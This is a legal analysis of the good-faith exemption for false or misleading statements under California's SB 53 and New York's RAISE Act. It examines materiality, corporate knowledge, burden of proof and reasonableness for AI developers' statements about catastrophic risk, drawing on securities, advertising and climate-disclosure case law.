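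Twelve years later, in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to events that might never happen. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been talking to a buyer. The Court held that whether such talks are material depends on both the probability and the size of the merger. Talks that will probably fail can still be material, because a merger may end a small company's existence. The Court also held that a company is not liable for a false denial if the thing it denied was insignificant.

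This reasoning fits catastrophic risk well. If an unpublished test raised a company's estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a catastrophe would still be unlikely, but a reasonable reader would probably want to know about the test. The size of the potential harm cannot make a fact material by itself, because then almost every detail of a safety test would be material.

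In OpenAI's published benchmark results, the model scored 90 percent on the 34 challenges that the company ran. Suppose OpenAI had not disclosed that it skipped six others. The model's score on the full set would have been about 92 percent if it had solved all six and about 77 percent if it had failed them all. Someone worried that the model was dangerous would learn very little from the difference between 90 and 92 percent, so the omission would probably have been immaterial to that reader, though disclosing the skipped challenges was still the better practice.

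In the phrase "materially false or misleading", "materially" most naturally applies to both "false" and "misleading". In New York's original wording, which the National Law Review summarized, it applied only to "misleading", so even a trivial falsehood could have broken the rule if the company knew about it. Under the amended text, a wrong date in a system card is unlikely to break the rule unless something important depends on that date.

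Deciding whose judgment counts is harder. *TSC* and *Basic* concern investors, who have a specific decision to make about a vote or a trade. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are meant to inform the public and the government, who make many different decisions. A hospital may be deciding whether to use a model, a legislator whether to support a bill, and a state official whether to ask the company for more information.

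The test can apply to people other than investors, because in *TSC* the Court drew on a general rule from the law of misrepresentation, under which a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it when deciding what to do. A court could apply that rule to the company's audience. For a television interview, the reasonable person would be an ordinary viewer, who may not know that "High capability" is a defined term. For a technical appendix, it might be someone who can read a benchmark score, and for a confidential summary, the state official who receives it.

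A standard based on a single expert reader would be a poor fit for laws that require publication on a public website, though a company might prefer it because an expert is harder to mislead. The Court in *TSC* also wanted doubts about whether information is important resolved in favor of the people the law protects, partly because management controls what the document contains. AI developers have at least as much control over their safety reports.

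### Silence, half-truths and vague praise

Saying nothing is usually not a misleading statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a company that stored fuel oil had not discussed a coming international limit on sulfur, which threatened demand for one of the fuels it stored. When it later announced a fall in storage contracts, its share price dropped 41 percent. An investor sued under a federal rule against misleading statements, arguing that the company had a legal duty to disclose the risk.

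The Court held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not "pure omissions." A half-truth is a statement that is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out critical qualifying information. In a pure omission, the company has made no statement that the missing fact could correct. A company that stays silent about something it had a legal duty to disclose has not automatically made a misleading statement.

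The state laws are similar to that federal rule in this respect. The California Legislature banned misleading statements without separately banning omissions, and the codified RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements*, uses the same wording. A developer that never discusses cyberattacks on its blog has therefore made no misleading statement about them there. Leaving assessment results out of a transparency report, however, would violate the separate duty to publish them. A developer tells a half-truth if it writes that its model "passed nine cybersecurity tests" but leaves out a tenth that showed dangerous abilities.

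Vague praise is also hard to penalize. Courts call it puffery, and in *Omnicare* the Supreme Court contrasted it with a "determinate, verifiable statement". "We take safety seriously" would usually be puffery, because no evidence could show it to be false, while "we test every model for biological risk before release" can be checked. Some statements mix the two. OpenAI's system card vaguely describes the default settings of its coding tool as "a robust baseline for risk mitigation", but it also says that these settings turn off network access, which anyone with the tool can check. A company that called a safeguard "robust" after its own testers had repeatedly defeated it would have less protection, because the word would then imply a basis the company knew it lacked.

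### Redactions that change the meaning

The redactions that both laws allow can also affect how readers understand the remaining text. A visible redaction with an explanation is less likely to mislead than a silent deletion because readers know that something is missing, although they cannot tell whether it would change their view of the rest.

Suppose a report stated, "The model did not help novices in our trials, except when we removed the refusal training," and the developer redacted the second half because it could help attackers. The remaining text makes a much stronger claim than the developer's researchers did. The permission to redact is in a separate subdivision and does not exempt the remaining text from the ban on false or misleading statements, though the developer could argue that the law allowed the redaction. The developer could have protected the same information by writing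 that the model did not help novices "under most of the conditions we tested".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how to warn readers about this problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed this at the start and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redaction rules in the two state laws did not govern the report, because it was METR's own work and not a document Anthropic had to publish, but a developer could use the same method in a required document.

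The public and private versions of a risk report can also differ in how certain they sound. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible".

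Anthropic could defend the public sentence by arguing that its best estimate was below two and that an opinion need not list every doubt. A critic could reply that this doubt was the company's own conclusion and concerned the exact number that the public sentence ruled out. That makes it more significant than one junior employee's objection. Materiality is less clear, because increases of 1.9 and 2.1 times may mean much the same for safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives each side some support. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

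### What is left for the good-faith clause

If courts follow *Omnicare*, the clause will have little effect on opinions. The table assumes that each statement is material.

| Statement | False or misleading? | Can the clause help? |
|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake about a fact | False | Yes, if the statement was reasonable |
| A wrong opinion that the company did not hold | False | No, because it was not in good faith |
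| A sincere opinion with its basis fairly disclosed | Neither, even if it proves wrong | The company does not need it |
| A sincere opinion that omits important contrary results | Probably misleading | Only if the statement was still reasonable |

The clause could still protect the company in the last row's scenario. Suppose the laboratory trial ended the night before publication, and its results had not reached the people who wrote the report. A court might find the published judgment misleading, because the company as a whole had the results, but still excuse it as honest and reasonable. More often, a misleading judgment will also be unreasonable. A company that published a low-risk judgment without the inquiry readers would expect will struggle to show that the judgment was reasonable. What counts as an adequate inquiry is disputed when the science is uncertain.

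The good-faith clause would matter far more if state courts rejected *Omnicare*'s first step, and the wording of the state laws gives them some reason to. The federal statute penalizes an untrue statement of a material "fact", and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that a ban on all untrue statements would have covered opinions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act ban false "statements" without mentioning facts. An Attorney General could therefore argue that a low-risk judgment is false if the risk was high, and that lawmakers added the good-faith clause to protect companies whose wrong judgments were honest and reasonable.

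The company's reading is probably better. In ordinary English, a person who sincerely says "I believe the risk is low" has told the truth. The clause still has a purpose on this reading, because it protects honest mistakes about facts. But a developer that writes "the risk is low" without "we believe" has a weaker argument that it stated only an opinion, so it is more likely to need the clause.

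## Good faith: whose belief counts and who must prove it

The exemption's good-faith requirement concerns what a company actually believed when it made a false or misleading statement. Neither law defines good faith or specifies whose belief counts in a company with thousands of employees. The laws also don't specify which side has to prove good faith, and that could decide a case with little evidence.

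### What "good faith" means

The simplest definition of good faith is honesty in fact, meaning that the speaker really believed the statement. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on business transactions that states have adopted in varying forms, also requires "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". Lawyers sometimes use "good faith" to mean only that a person did not intend to deceive anyone.

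Suppose a developer's spokesman tells a reporter that none of the company's tests found the model useful for making a biological weapon. He has no idea what the results are, but he does not want to mislead anybody. He acted in good faith if that means only a lack of intent to deceive, but not if it means honesty in fact, because he claimed to know something about which he had no real belief.

Honesty in fact is the reading of "good faith" that best fits the clause. The clause separately requires that a statement be reasonable, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. If good faith already included reasonable standards, the separate requirement would add little. The overlap is only partial, since "fair dealing" is about treating people fairly, not checking facts carefully. But the commercial definition was written for businesses that deal with each other, so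 it is an awkward test of whether a company was honest with the public.

SB 53's whistleblower section supports the same reading. The text published by FindLaw lets certain employees use a company's anonymous reporting channel if they believe "in good faith" that something is wrong, but it protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that an employee could meet the good-faith standard without meeting the reasonable-cause standard. If good faith means sincere belief in the whistleblower section, it should normally mean the same where the law covers a company's own statements about danger.

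The two states' commercial codes also define good faith differently. California has adopted the broader definition, while New York kept honesty in fact alone. If judges in each state borrowed their own code's definition, identical clauses would have different meanings. But the results would rarely differ, because both states also require a statement to be reasonable.

Good faith requires an honest belief that the overall impression a statement gives is accurate, so an executive who publishes only accurate sentences, knowing that together they will mislead readers, is not acting in good faith. A belief can still be honest if it benefits the person who holds it. Executives often have shares or bonuses that depend on a successful launch, which gives a court a reason to examine their evidence closely but does not prove that they were lying.

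### Whose belief counts as the company's

Suppose the developer puts the same claim in a transparency report. A communications manager drafts it from a summary and a vice president approves it, and both believe the claim. The head of biological testing knows that one trial found the opposite.

The case would be easy if the vice president had known about the trial. She had authority to publish the report, so her dishonesty would count as the company's, and the manager's innocence would not help. The case is harder when the people who wrote and approved the sentence believed it but someone else at the company knew it was false.

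Ordinary agency law, which covers people who act on another's behalf, often treats a company as knowing what its employees know. The leading New York authority is *Kirschner v KPMG LLP*, decided by the state's Court of Appeals in 2010. The case arose partly from the collapse of Refco, a brokerage whose insiders had committed fraud, and the court had to decide whether a trustee suing for the company's creditors could recover from its outside advisers. It held that the law presumes employees pass on what they learn within the scope of their authority, whether or not they were likely to do so in a particular case. In *Chaikovska v. Ernst & Young, LLP* (published by Counsel Stack), also from 2010, a New York appellate court applied the rule to information that nobody had "actually communicated".

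New York recognizes only a narrow exception, for an employee who has "totally abandoned" the company's interests, for example by stealing from it. If the head of testing hid the trial to protect her bonus, the exception would probably not apply, because the company also benefited from launching the model.

California's rule depends more on what the employee should have done. Under section 2332 of the Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a company has notice of what its agent ought to pass on "in good faith and the exercise of ordinary care and diligence". In one house sale case, an agent knew of structural defects and had the house repainted, which hid them. The Supreme Court of California treated the sellers as knowing what he knew, although the contract said he had no authority to make representations about the property. The head of testing plainly ought to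 have reported a trial that contradicted a public claim. A researcher who received the result late on the night before publication might have a better excuse for not reporting it.

But these rules concern what a company knows, while the clause's exemption depends on whether a statement was honest. A court that applied the rules in full would deny the exemption whenever any responsible employee knew the truth. The exemption would then rarely apply, because somebody in the company could have corrected most honest mistakes about its own tests.

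Federal courts have struggled with the related question of whether to combine facts that different employees knew separately. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court in Boston let a jury do so when deciding whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. Courts have been more cautious about inferring dishonesty. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), as summarized by Justia, an investor sued the manufacturers of an allegedly defective surgical gown for fraud. The federal appeals court in New York refused to infer a fraudulent state of mind from the knowledge of employees unconnected to the challenged statements. It also refused to infer one merely because the gown was a key product that senior managers would be expected to know about.

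*Jackson* would help a developer less than it appears to, because the investor in that case had to allege facts that strongly suggested intent to deceive, whereas the Attorney General does not have to prove intent under either state law. Still, the court's focus on people connected to the statement is a sensible way to apply the good-faith clause. The developer should lose the exemption if anyone who drafted, checked or approved the statement, or supplied information for it, knew it was false.

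Under that approach, the company did not act in good faith if the head of testing wrote the summary and left out the trial. Otherwise a company could protect itself by giving incomplete information to an honest spokesman. If she had not seen the report and nobody had asked her about it, the company could still claim it was honest, but it would have trouble explaining why it was reasonable to publish a claim about biological tests without consulting her.

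Outside evaluators are a separate case. Ahead of Schedule Law's *What Is Imputed Agent Knowledge Under California's Real Estate Disclosure Rules* (2017) describes a lawsuit in which a buyer argued that sellers must have known about a building's defects because their construction professionals did. The sellers won, and LexPlug's *RSB Vineyards, LLC v. Orsi* explains that the appeals court would not treat them as knowing what their architect and engineer knew from technical work. An AI developer could make the same argument about a problem that an outside laboratory noticed, but only if the laboratory had not sent its findings to the company.

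### Choosing not to find out

A company might try to keep its belief honest by avoiding bad news. For example, it might cancel a test because it expects an unwelcome result, then announce that it has found no evidence of danger.

Courts call this willful blindness, and they often treat it as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. The Court found enough evidence of willful blindness but also held that recklessness and negligence do not meet the standard.

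*Global-Tech* interpreted a federal patent statute, so it does not bind a state court applying the good-faith clause. But its reasoning fits the clause well, because someone who strongly suspects that a claim is false does not honestly believe it. A developer that hired an outside evaluator but withheld the version of the model most likely to fail would be much like the fryer company.

Most decisions not to run a test are less suspicious. Tests cost money and take time, and there may be no good test for a particular danger. An executive might refuse a safety team's proposal for a four-month laboratory trial. Her refusal does not suggest dishonesty if she writes that the trial would cost $3 million and duplicate earlier work, but writing that the company "does not want that number before launch" suggests that she expected a bad result. Even that message would not be conclusive, because she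 might have thought a false alarm was likely.

Whatever the executive believed, canceling a trial that the framework promised would still break the compliance duty.

### Evidence of what the company believed

A court can't observe a belief directly, so it would have to infer it from what people wrote and did. Drafts of the statement may be the best evidence. If a draft read "we cannot rule out that the model helps novices" and the published version read "the model does not help novices", the company would need to explain the change. It could point to new test results, but a margin comment that the first version "looks bad" would not be a good explanation.

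Approval records show who took responsibility for the statement and what that person had seen. A vice president who signed off after reading the full results may have known too much to claim an honest mistake, while one who received only a two-line summary can more easily claim that she was misled. It would then matter who wrote the summary and what that person left out.

Internal disagreement does not by itself show dishonesty. Researchers often disagree about what a test means, and an executive can read an objection, consider it and honestly reject it. A written reply addressing the objection would support the company's good-faith defense. The company would look much worse if it had removed the objector from the email list and published the disputed claim an hour later.

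Outsiders may have trouble getting these records. California's five-year retention rule for redacted information does not cover drafts, chat messages or approval records. General rules against destroying evidence apply only once a lawsuit is foreseeable. A company that automatically deletes messages after 90 days could therefore lose most of the record before anyone questions a statement.

SB 53's internal reporting channel may preserve some evidence of what a company's leaders knew. A large developer must send monthly updates on its investigation to an employee who uses the channel, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee reports in February that a claim about biological risk is false, the officers should have heard about it by the end of May. If the company repeated the claim in June, it could no longer plead that its leaders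 were unaware of the problem. It could still argue that they had investigated the report and honestly concluded that the employee was wrong.

The law exempts the company from sharing the report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses. An accused vice president might then honestly not know about the report, although the other officers would.

### Which employees can come forward

Much of this evidence would probably reach the Attorney General through employees. SB 53 bars retaliation against "covered employees" (staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents) for taking information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate the problem, but its list does not include journalists.

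The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. A false statement by the developer falls under the second ground, so an employee who reports one does not have to show that a catastrophe is likely.

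Other employees can report violations too. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who have reason to believe their employer is violating a state or federal statute, according to a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations. SB 53 expressly preserves this protection for people who are not covered employees. The communications manager who drafted the false claim could therefore report it, even if her job had nothing to do with safety incidents. She would have less protection for reporting a dangerous practice that broke no law.

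Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the definition of a covered employee for leaving out contractors, consultants and outside auditors. This is a serious gap when it comes to evidence of bad faith, because companies often hire outsiders to test their models. Luskin also objects that employees need more than a good-faith concern to be protected. LawAI, by contrast, considers the "reasonable cause to believe" standard friendly to whistleblowers. For false statements, LawAI's view is more persuasive, since an employee who has seen contrary test results will usually have reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred.

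Under the good-faith clause, a false claim does not violate the ban if the company's leaders made an honest and reasonable mistake. An employee may not know what they believed, but the law requires reasonable cause, not certainty, and a court is unlikely to expect her to investigate her superiors' state of mind before she reports the claim.

New York offers less specific protection. According to the National Law Review, the original RAISE Act prohibited retaliation, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits whistleblower protections, so employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. LawAI notes that the general law protects contractors and covers dangers that do not break any law, so in those respects a contractor in New York may be better protected than one in California.

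### Who has to prove good faith in California

The Attorney General must prove that a statement was materially false or misleading. It is harder to say whether the Attorney General must also prove that the company lacked good faith, or whether the company must prove its own good faith.

According to Public.Law's *CA Evid Code Section 115*, California's Evidence Code normally requires proof by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a fact is more likely true than not. Section 500, in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, requires each party to prove the facts essential to its own claim or defense. It does not specify whether good faith is part of the company's defense or its absence is part of the state's claim.

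The best authority on that point is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Simpson Strong-Tie Co. v. Gore* (2010). A manufacturer of galvanized screws sued a lawyer over a newspaper advertisement that invited owners of wood decks to call him about possible legal claims. The lawyer asked the court to dismiss the case under a statute that protects public speech from meritless lawsuits. The manufacturer answered that an exemption for commercial speech applied, and the two sides disputed who had to prove it.

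The court placed the burden on the manufacturer under the long-standing rule that a party claiming an exemption from a general statute must show that it qualifies. It held that section 500 had not changed this rule. The exemption in *Simpson* opened by providing that the speech statute "does not apply" to certain claims, and the good-faith clause uses the same phrase. A developer that invokes the clause claims an exemption from a general ban, so it would probably have to prove both that it was honest and that its statement was reasonable.

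The company's best reply is based on sections 520 and 521 in Justia's *2009 California Evidence Code* (2009), which require a party who accuses someone of wrongdoing, or of failing to take proper care, to prove the accusation. A developer could argue that a state seeking a penalty for a careless or dishonest statement is making both accusations. It could also cite the Assembly committee's remark that the clause "clarifies" the ban. On that reading, bad faith or unreasonableness would be part of the violation, although the enacted wording fits the committee's description poorly.

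This argument is weaker than the one based on *Simpson*. SB 53's ban is complete without any mention of care or honesty, and the developer raises both only when it claims the exemption.

Other California statutes say explicitly who bears the burden of proof. *Cal. Health & Saf. Code § 111850* puts the burden of proving an exemption on the person who claims it, and so does a provision in FindLaw's *California Code, Financial Code*. SB 53 also assigns burdens in retaliation cases. Once an employee shows that protected activity contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without that activity. The good-faith clause doesn't assign a burden, which more naturally leaves the ordinary rules in place, including the rule in *Simpson* and the lower standard of a preponderance. A developer could still argue that lawmakers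 would have assigned the burden just as clearly in this clause if they had wanted companies to carry it.

The company could also argue that the constitutional right to free speech is a "compelling" reason, under *Simpson*, for courts to move the burden of proof. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court let a state sue fundraisers who had allegedly lied to donors. It noted that the state had to prove a knowing falsehood by clear and convincing evidence, which helped protect honest speech. The company might object that SB 53 instead makes speakers prove their own honesty. The state would answer that it still has to prove the statement false or misleading. The objection would be strongest for an interview or legislative testimony and weakest for a document that the law requires.

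Even if the state had to disprove good faith, the company might have to produce evidence first. California distinguishes the burden of persuading the court from the burden of producing evidence. Alexi, a legal research service, excerpts a 2013 California appellate opinion saying that when only the defendant has the evidence needed to establish a fact, the defendant must produce it, even though the other side is bringing the claim. Internal drafts and approval records are good examples of such evidence, though whistleblowers or outside evaluators might give the Attorney General copies of some of them.

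### Exceptions and provisos in New York

New York courts traditionally distinguish an exception, which the prosecution in a criminal case must allege and disprove, from a proviso, which the defendant must raise as a defense. The Court of Appeals said in *People v. Kohut* (1972) that an exception is normally part of the provision that defines the offense, while a proviso is outside it. The distinction would apply to a civil penalty case only by analogy.

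The good-faith clause is difficult to classify as either an exception or a proviso. In the New York State Senate's text, it looks like an exception because it is in the same subdivision as the ban. But it also looks like a proviso, because it is in a separate paragraph after a ban that makes sense on its own.

The penalty section gives the developer some help. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* shows that the Attorney General may seek a penalty for a statement made "in violation of subdivision four". The good-faith clause is part of subdivision four, so a statement it exempts cannot violate that subdivision. A developer could therefore argue that the state must prove that the clause does not apply. The Attorney General could reply that every exemption has this effect, so it does not settle who must prove this one. It would also be odd to make the state disprove a belief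 that the company has never claimed to hold.

A New York court would therefore probably require the developer at least to raise the defense and offer some evidence for it. The developer may also have to persuade the court, but this is less certain than in California because no known decision like *Simpson* covers a civil ban with this structure.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

The burden of proof decides the case only when the judge cannot tell from the evidence what the company believed. Suppose the vice president who approved the false claim has died, the company has deleted its chat messages, and two colleagues disagree about whether she ever saw the trial results. If the judge finds the two accounts equally likely and the company has to prove good faith, it loses and may owe up to $1 million in California. If the state has to disprove good faith, the company pays nothing.

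The burden of proof also affects how companies behave before any dispute. A developer that expects to have to prove its honesty has a reason to record who checked a claim, what they read and how they dealt with objections. If it expects the state to bear the burden, it gains more from keeping few records, although a judge might draw an unfavorable inference if it deliberately destroyed records.

### Relying on lawyers' advice

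A company may want to show good faith by proving that its lawyers approved the statement. This can help with a claim such as "we complied with our framework" if the framework is ambiguous and the lawyers gave a considered view of what it required. It helps much less with a claim about what a model can do, because a lawyer's approval does not show that anyone believed the science. Courts also usually expect a company that relies on legal advice to have given its lawyers all the important facts and followed their advice, so approval from a lawyer who was never told about a trial whose results contradicted the statement would be weak evidence of good faith.

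Relying on the advice can also expose a company's other communications with its lawyers. These are normally confidential, but the company cannot disclose the helpful ones and withhold the rest. If it defends itself by citing its lawyers' approval, it will probably have to hand over other communications on the same subject, including any email in which a lawyer warned that the claim was too strong.

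A company can sometimes lose the confidentiality of its legal advice without mentioning its lawyers. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), an investor accused of securities fraud wanted to testify that he believed his conduct was legal. The federal appeals court in New York ruled that this testimony would open his conversations with his lawyers to questioning, because they might show what he really believed about the law. California's highest court was more protective in *Southern California Gas Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1990). It let a utility keep legal advice confidential even though the utility was defending its conduct as reasonable, because the utility did not rely on that advice.

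A company can therefore prove good faith more safely through the people who knew the subject. If the head of testing can explain what she believed about a model's abilities and produce the results she relied on, the company may never need to mention its lawyers. Good faith is harder to prove this way when the statement is about legal compliance, because the people who believed it may have relied only on what the lawyers told them.

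## Reasonable under the circumstances when risk estimates are uncertain

An honest company can still lose the exemption, because its statement must also have been "reasonable under the circumstances". This condition is objective and depends on what a careful developer with the same information could have said at the time. It is hard to apply to catastrophic risk from AI, because nobody has a settled way to measure that risk and careful people disagree widely about it.

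### What a careful developer could have said

The circumstances of a statement include what the company knew, what it could easily have found out, and how much time it had. A team that spends six weeks writing a transparency report can look up test results, but an executive answering an unexpected question in a live interview can't. The stakes matter too. The findings in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refer to due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A court could therefore expect a company to check a claim that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen more carefully than a claim about how many employees work on safety.

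In both laws, "reasonable" describes the statement, not the research behind it. Even a company with an excellent testing program fails the condition if it overstates its results. A company that did no testing would have a weak defense if it argued that the clause doesn't mention investigation. Its lack of evidence is one of the circumstances, and a careful developer with no evidence would say so or say nothing.

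As with good faith, a court should judge reasonableness by what the company could have known when it made the statement. If a developer relies on a thorough security review to write in March that theft of its model weights is unlikely, and thieves steal them in May through a previously unknown software flaw, the theft does not make the March statement unreasonable. The statement would be unreasonable if the review had described the flaw and nobody at the company had read that page.

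Several older rules similarly combine honesty and reasonableness. They do not bind courts applying SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but they show what judges and agencies have required in practice.

### Wrong forecasts under SEC Rule 175

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the U.S. stock market, adopted Rule 175 in 1978. Until then it had discouraged companies from publishing projections, because statements about the future are less reliable than those about the past. The rule (*17 CFR § 230.175*, 2024) protects a projection unless someone shows that the company made it "without a reasonable basis" or disclosed it "other than in good faith". It covers management's plans and financial projections, such as those for revenue and capital spending.

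A federal appeals court in Chicago applied the rule in *Wielgos v. Commonwealth Edison Co.* (1989). Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois electric utility, was building five nuclear reactors when it sold three million shares in December 1983. In its filings, the company estimated that one pair of reactors would cost $3.34 billion. That estimate was a year old, and a team of employees had already produced a higher one, which senior managers had not yet reviewed. Five weeks after the sale, the company raised its estimate by $330 million, and an investor sued.

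Commonwealth Edison won without a trial. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that projections "need not be correct; it is enough that they have a reasonable basis". The company had used the best information available when it made the estimate, and it had warned investors in September that one reactor would probably be late and cost more. It did not have to publish a tentative internal figure unless that figure was certain enough to make the published one materially misleading.

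Much of this would help an AI developer. A risk estimate can be reasonable even if it proves wrong, and a company can publish its best estimate without publishing every draft number its researchers discussed.

Other parts of the decision fit AI less well. Commonwealth Edison had raised its cost estimate every January, and Easterbrook accepted this predictable bias largely because professional analysts knew of it and adjusted for it. Readers of a transparency report have no stock price that sums up experts' views. He also wrote that errors in one direction could suggest the lack of a reasonable basis or even of good faith. If a developer announces that three models in a row are safely below a danger threshold, and has to revise each risk assessment upward within months, a court should scrutinize the fourth announcement closely.

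Rule 175 also puts the burden of proof on the person challenging the projection, through the words "unless it is shown". The good-faith clause does not contain those words.

### Easy checks under section 11

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the statute at issue in *Omnicare*, makes directors, underwriters and others liable for material falsehoods in a document that offers shares or bonds to the public. *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, the section's text in the U.S. Code, lets them avoid liability by proving that they believed the statements and had, "after reasonable investigation, reasonable ground to believe" them. The standard of reasonableness is the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property. The issuing company cannot use this defense. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more generous because they excuse the company itself.

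The best-known decision on the defense is *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (1968), from a federal trial court in New York. BarChris built bowling alleys and sold bonds in 1961 with a prospectus full of errors. Grant, a director and lawyer, had drafted much of it. The judge found that Grant honestly believed the prospectus was accurate, but held that his defense failed except on the audited figures, because he had not checked things he could easily have checked. For example, the prospectus claimed $6,905,000 in unfilled orders, overstating them by about $4,490,000, and Grant had never asked to see the contracts. He had also reused passages from an earlier prospectus that were accurate in January but no longer so in May.

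The judge did not expect Grant to audit the company, but wrote that "to require a check of matters easily verifiable is not unreasonable". He also expected more of Grant than of directors who had no part in the drafting.

The same line would work well for AI developers. Before a company announces that its model passed 40 safety tests, someone can open the results and count the passes. If the company copies the paragraph on biological risk from the last model's system card into the new one, someone can check whether the tests were repeated. A developer that skips such checks will struggle to argue that the resulting mistake was reasonable. Repeating a four-month laboratory trial to confirm its result is closer to an audit, and a court would need a special reason to expect it, such as signs that the trial had gone wrong.

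A developer could object that section 11 requires an "investigation" and the good-faith clause does not. That difference is some reason not to require extensive research, but little reason to excuse the developer from reading its own records.

### Evidence before the claim in advertising law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. agency that polices deceptive advertising, requires companies to have evidence before they make a claim. Under its policy statement on the subject, FTC (1984), an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim about a product. If the advertisement mentions a kind of evidence, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that much. Otherwise the agency weighs six factors:

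- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of getting evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

Evidence that a company gathers after an advertisement runs doesn't excuse it for having had none before. The FTC may still consider that evidence when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek.

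A dispute over pomegranate juice shows how demanding this can be. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order that barred POM from claiming that its products treat or prevent a disease without at least one randomized controlled trial in humans. It rejected the FTC's blanket demand for two trials because the agency had not sufficiently justified it. According to the FDA Law Blog's *DC Circuit Squeezes the Juice Out of POM Wonderful* (2015), the court also found that words such as "preliminary" had not effectively qualified POM's claims, but it allowed companies to rely on weaker evidence if they clearly disclose its limits.

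The FTC has applied the same approach to AI. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The agency's complaint alleged that independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content and that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The FTC later finalized the settlement order. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the allegations were correct, but the alleged mistake of generalizing a result from one setting to all settings is common in AI testing.

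The six factors would make it harder for a developer to justify writing, "Our model gives novices no meaningful help in making a biological weapon." A false claim could have catastrophic consequences, and a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford even a $3 million laboratory trial. But experts have not agreed how much evidence such a claim needs. Under *POM*, the developer could instead make a narrower claim and disclose what it did not test.

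Advertising law is stricter than the two AI laws in one respect. The FTC can act against a company that lacked evidence for a claim, even if the claim was true. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the Attorney General must first prove that the statement was materially false or misleading.

### Hard-to-measure emissions under SB 253

California lawmakers included a similar protection in SB 253, a climate disclosure law passed in 2023, before SB 53. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report their greenhouse gas emissions, including "scope 3" emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and other outside sources. The law bars administrative penalties for scope 3 misstatements "made with a reasonable basis and disclosed in good faith".

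The protection does not cover emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it buys, which it can measure from fuel records and electricity bills. SB 253 also requires companies to calculate their emissions using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard that allows industry averages and other substitute data when exact figures are unavailable. A furniture company that doesn't know how much diesel a supplier's trucks burned can use a typical figure for trucks of that size. Scope 3 reporting starts only in 2027, and until 2030 the state can penalize companies only for failing to file, so the wording has had no real test.

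The good-faith clause in SB 53 is broader because it covers easily checked facts as well as uncertain estimates. A court can still treat the two differently, since how easily a company could have checked a fact is one of the circumstances. Lawmakers wrote "reasonable under the circumstances" in SB 53 where SB 253 has "reasonable basis". A developer could argue that they wanted a looser test. A prosecutor could argue that they wanted a stricter one, which requires the statement itself to be reasonable and not only the data behind it, and this reading follows the grammar more closely.

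The larger difference is that emissions reporting has an accepted method and frontier AI does not.

### What can stand in for an industry standard

Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI lacks a "rigorous science" of evaluation. SB 53 nevertheless requires each large developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the law does not name any. Published documents a developer might choose, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology or the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, mostly describe a process of identifying risks, testing for them, recording the results and involving outsiders. A company that followed such a process has some evidence of care, but it still has to show that what it said about the risks matched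 its results.

Courts often look at what other companies do when deciding what is reasonable. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) makes this point about the "reasonable measures" that another California law requires of chatbot companies. If most of an industry takes one approach, it is hard to persuade a judge that the law requires more, and companies then have less reason to exceed the minimum. The problem is worse for frontier AI because so few companies build these models. They could all stop running an expensive test without any agreement to do so, and each could then cite the others to defend its decision.

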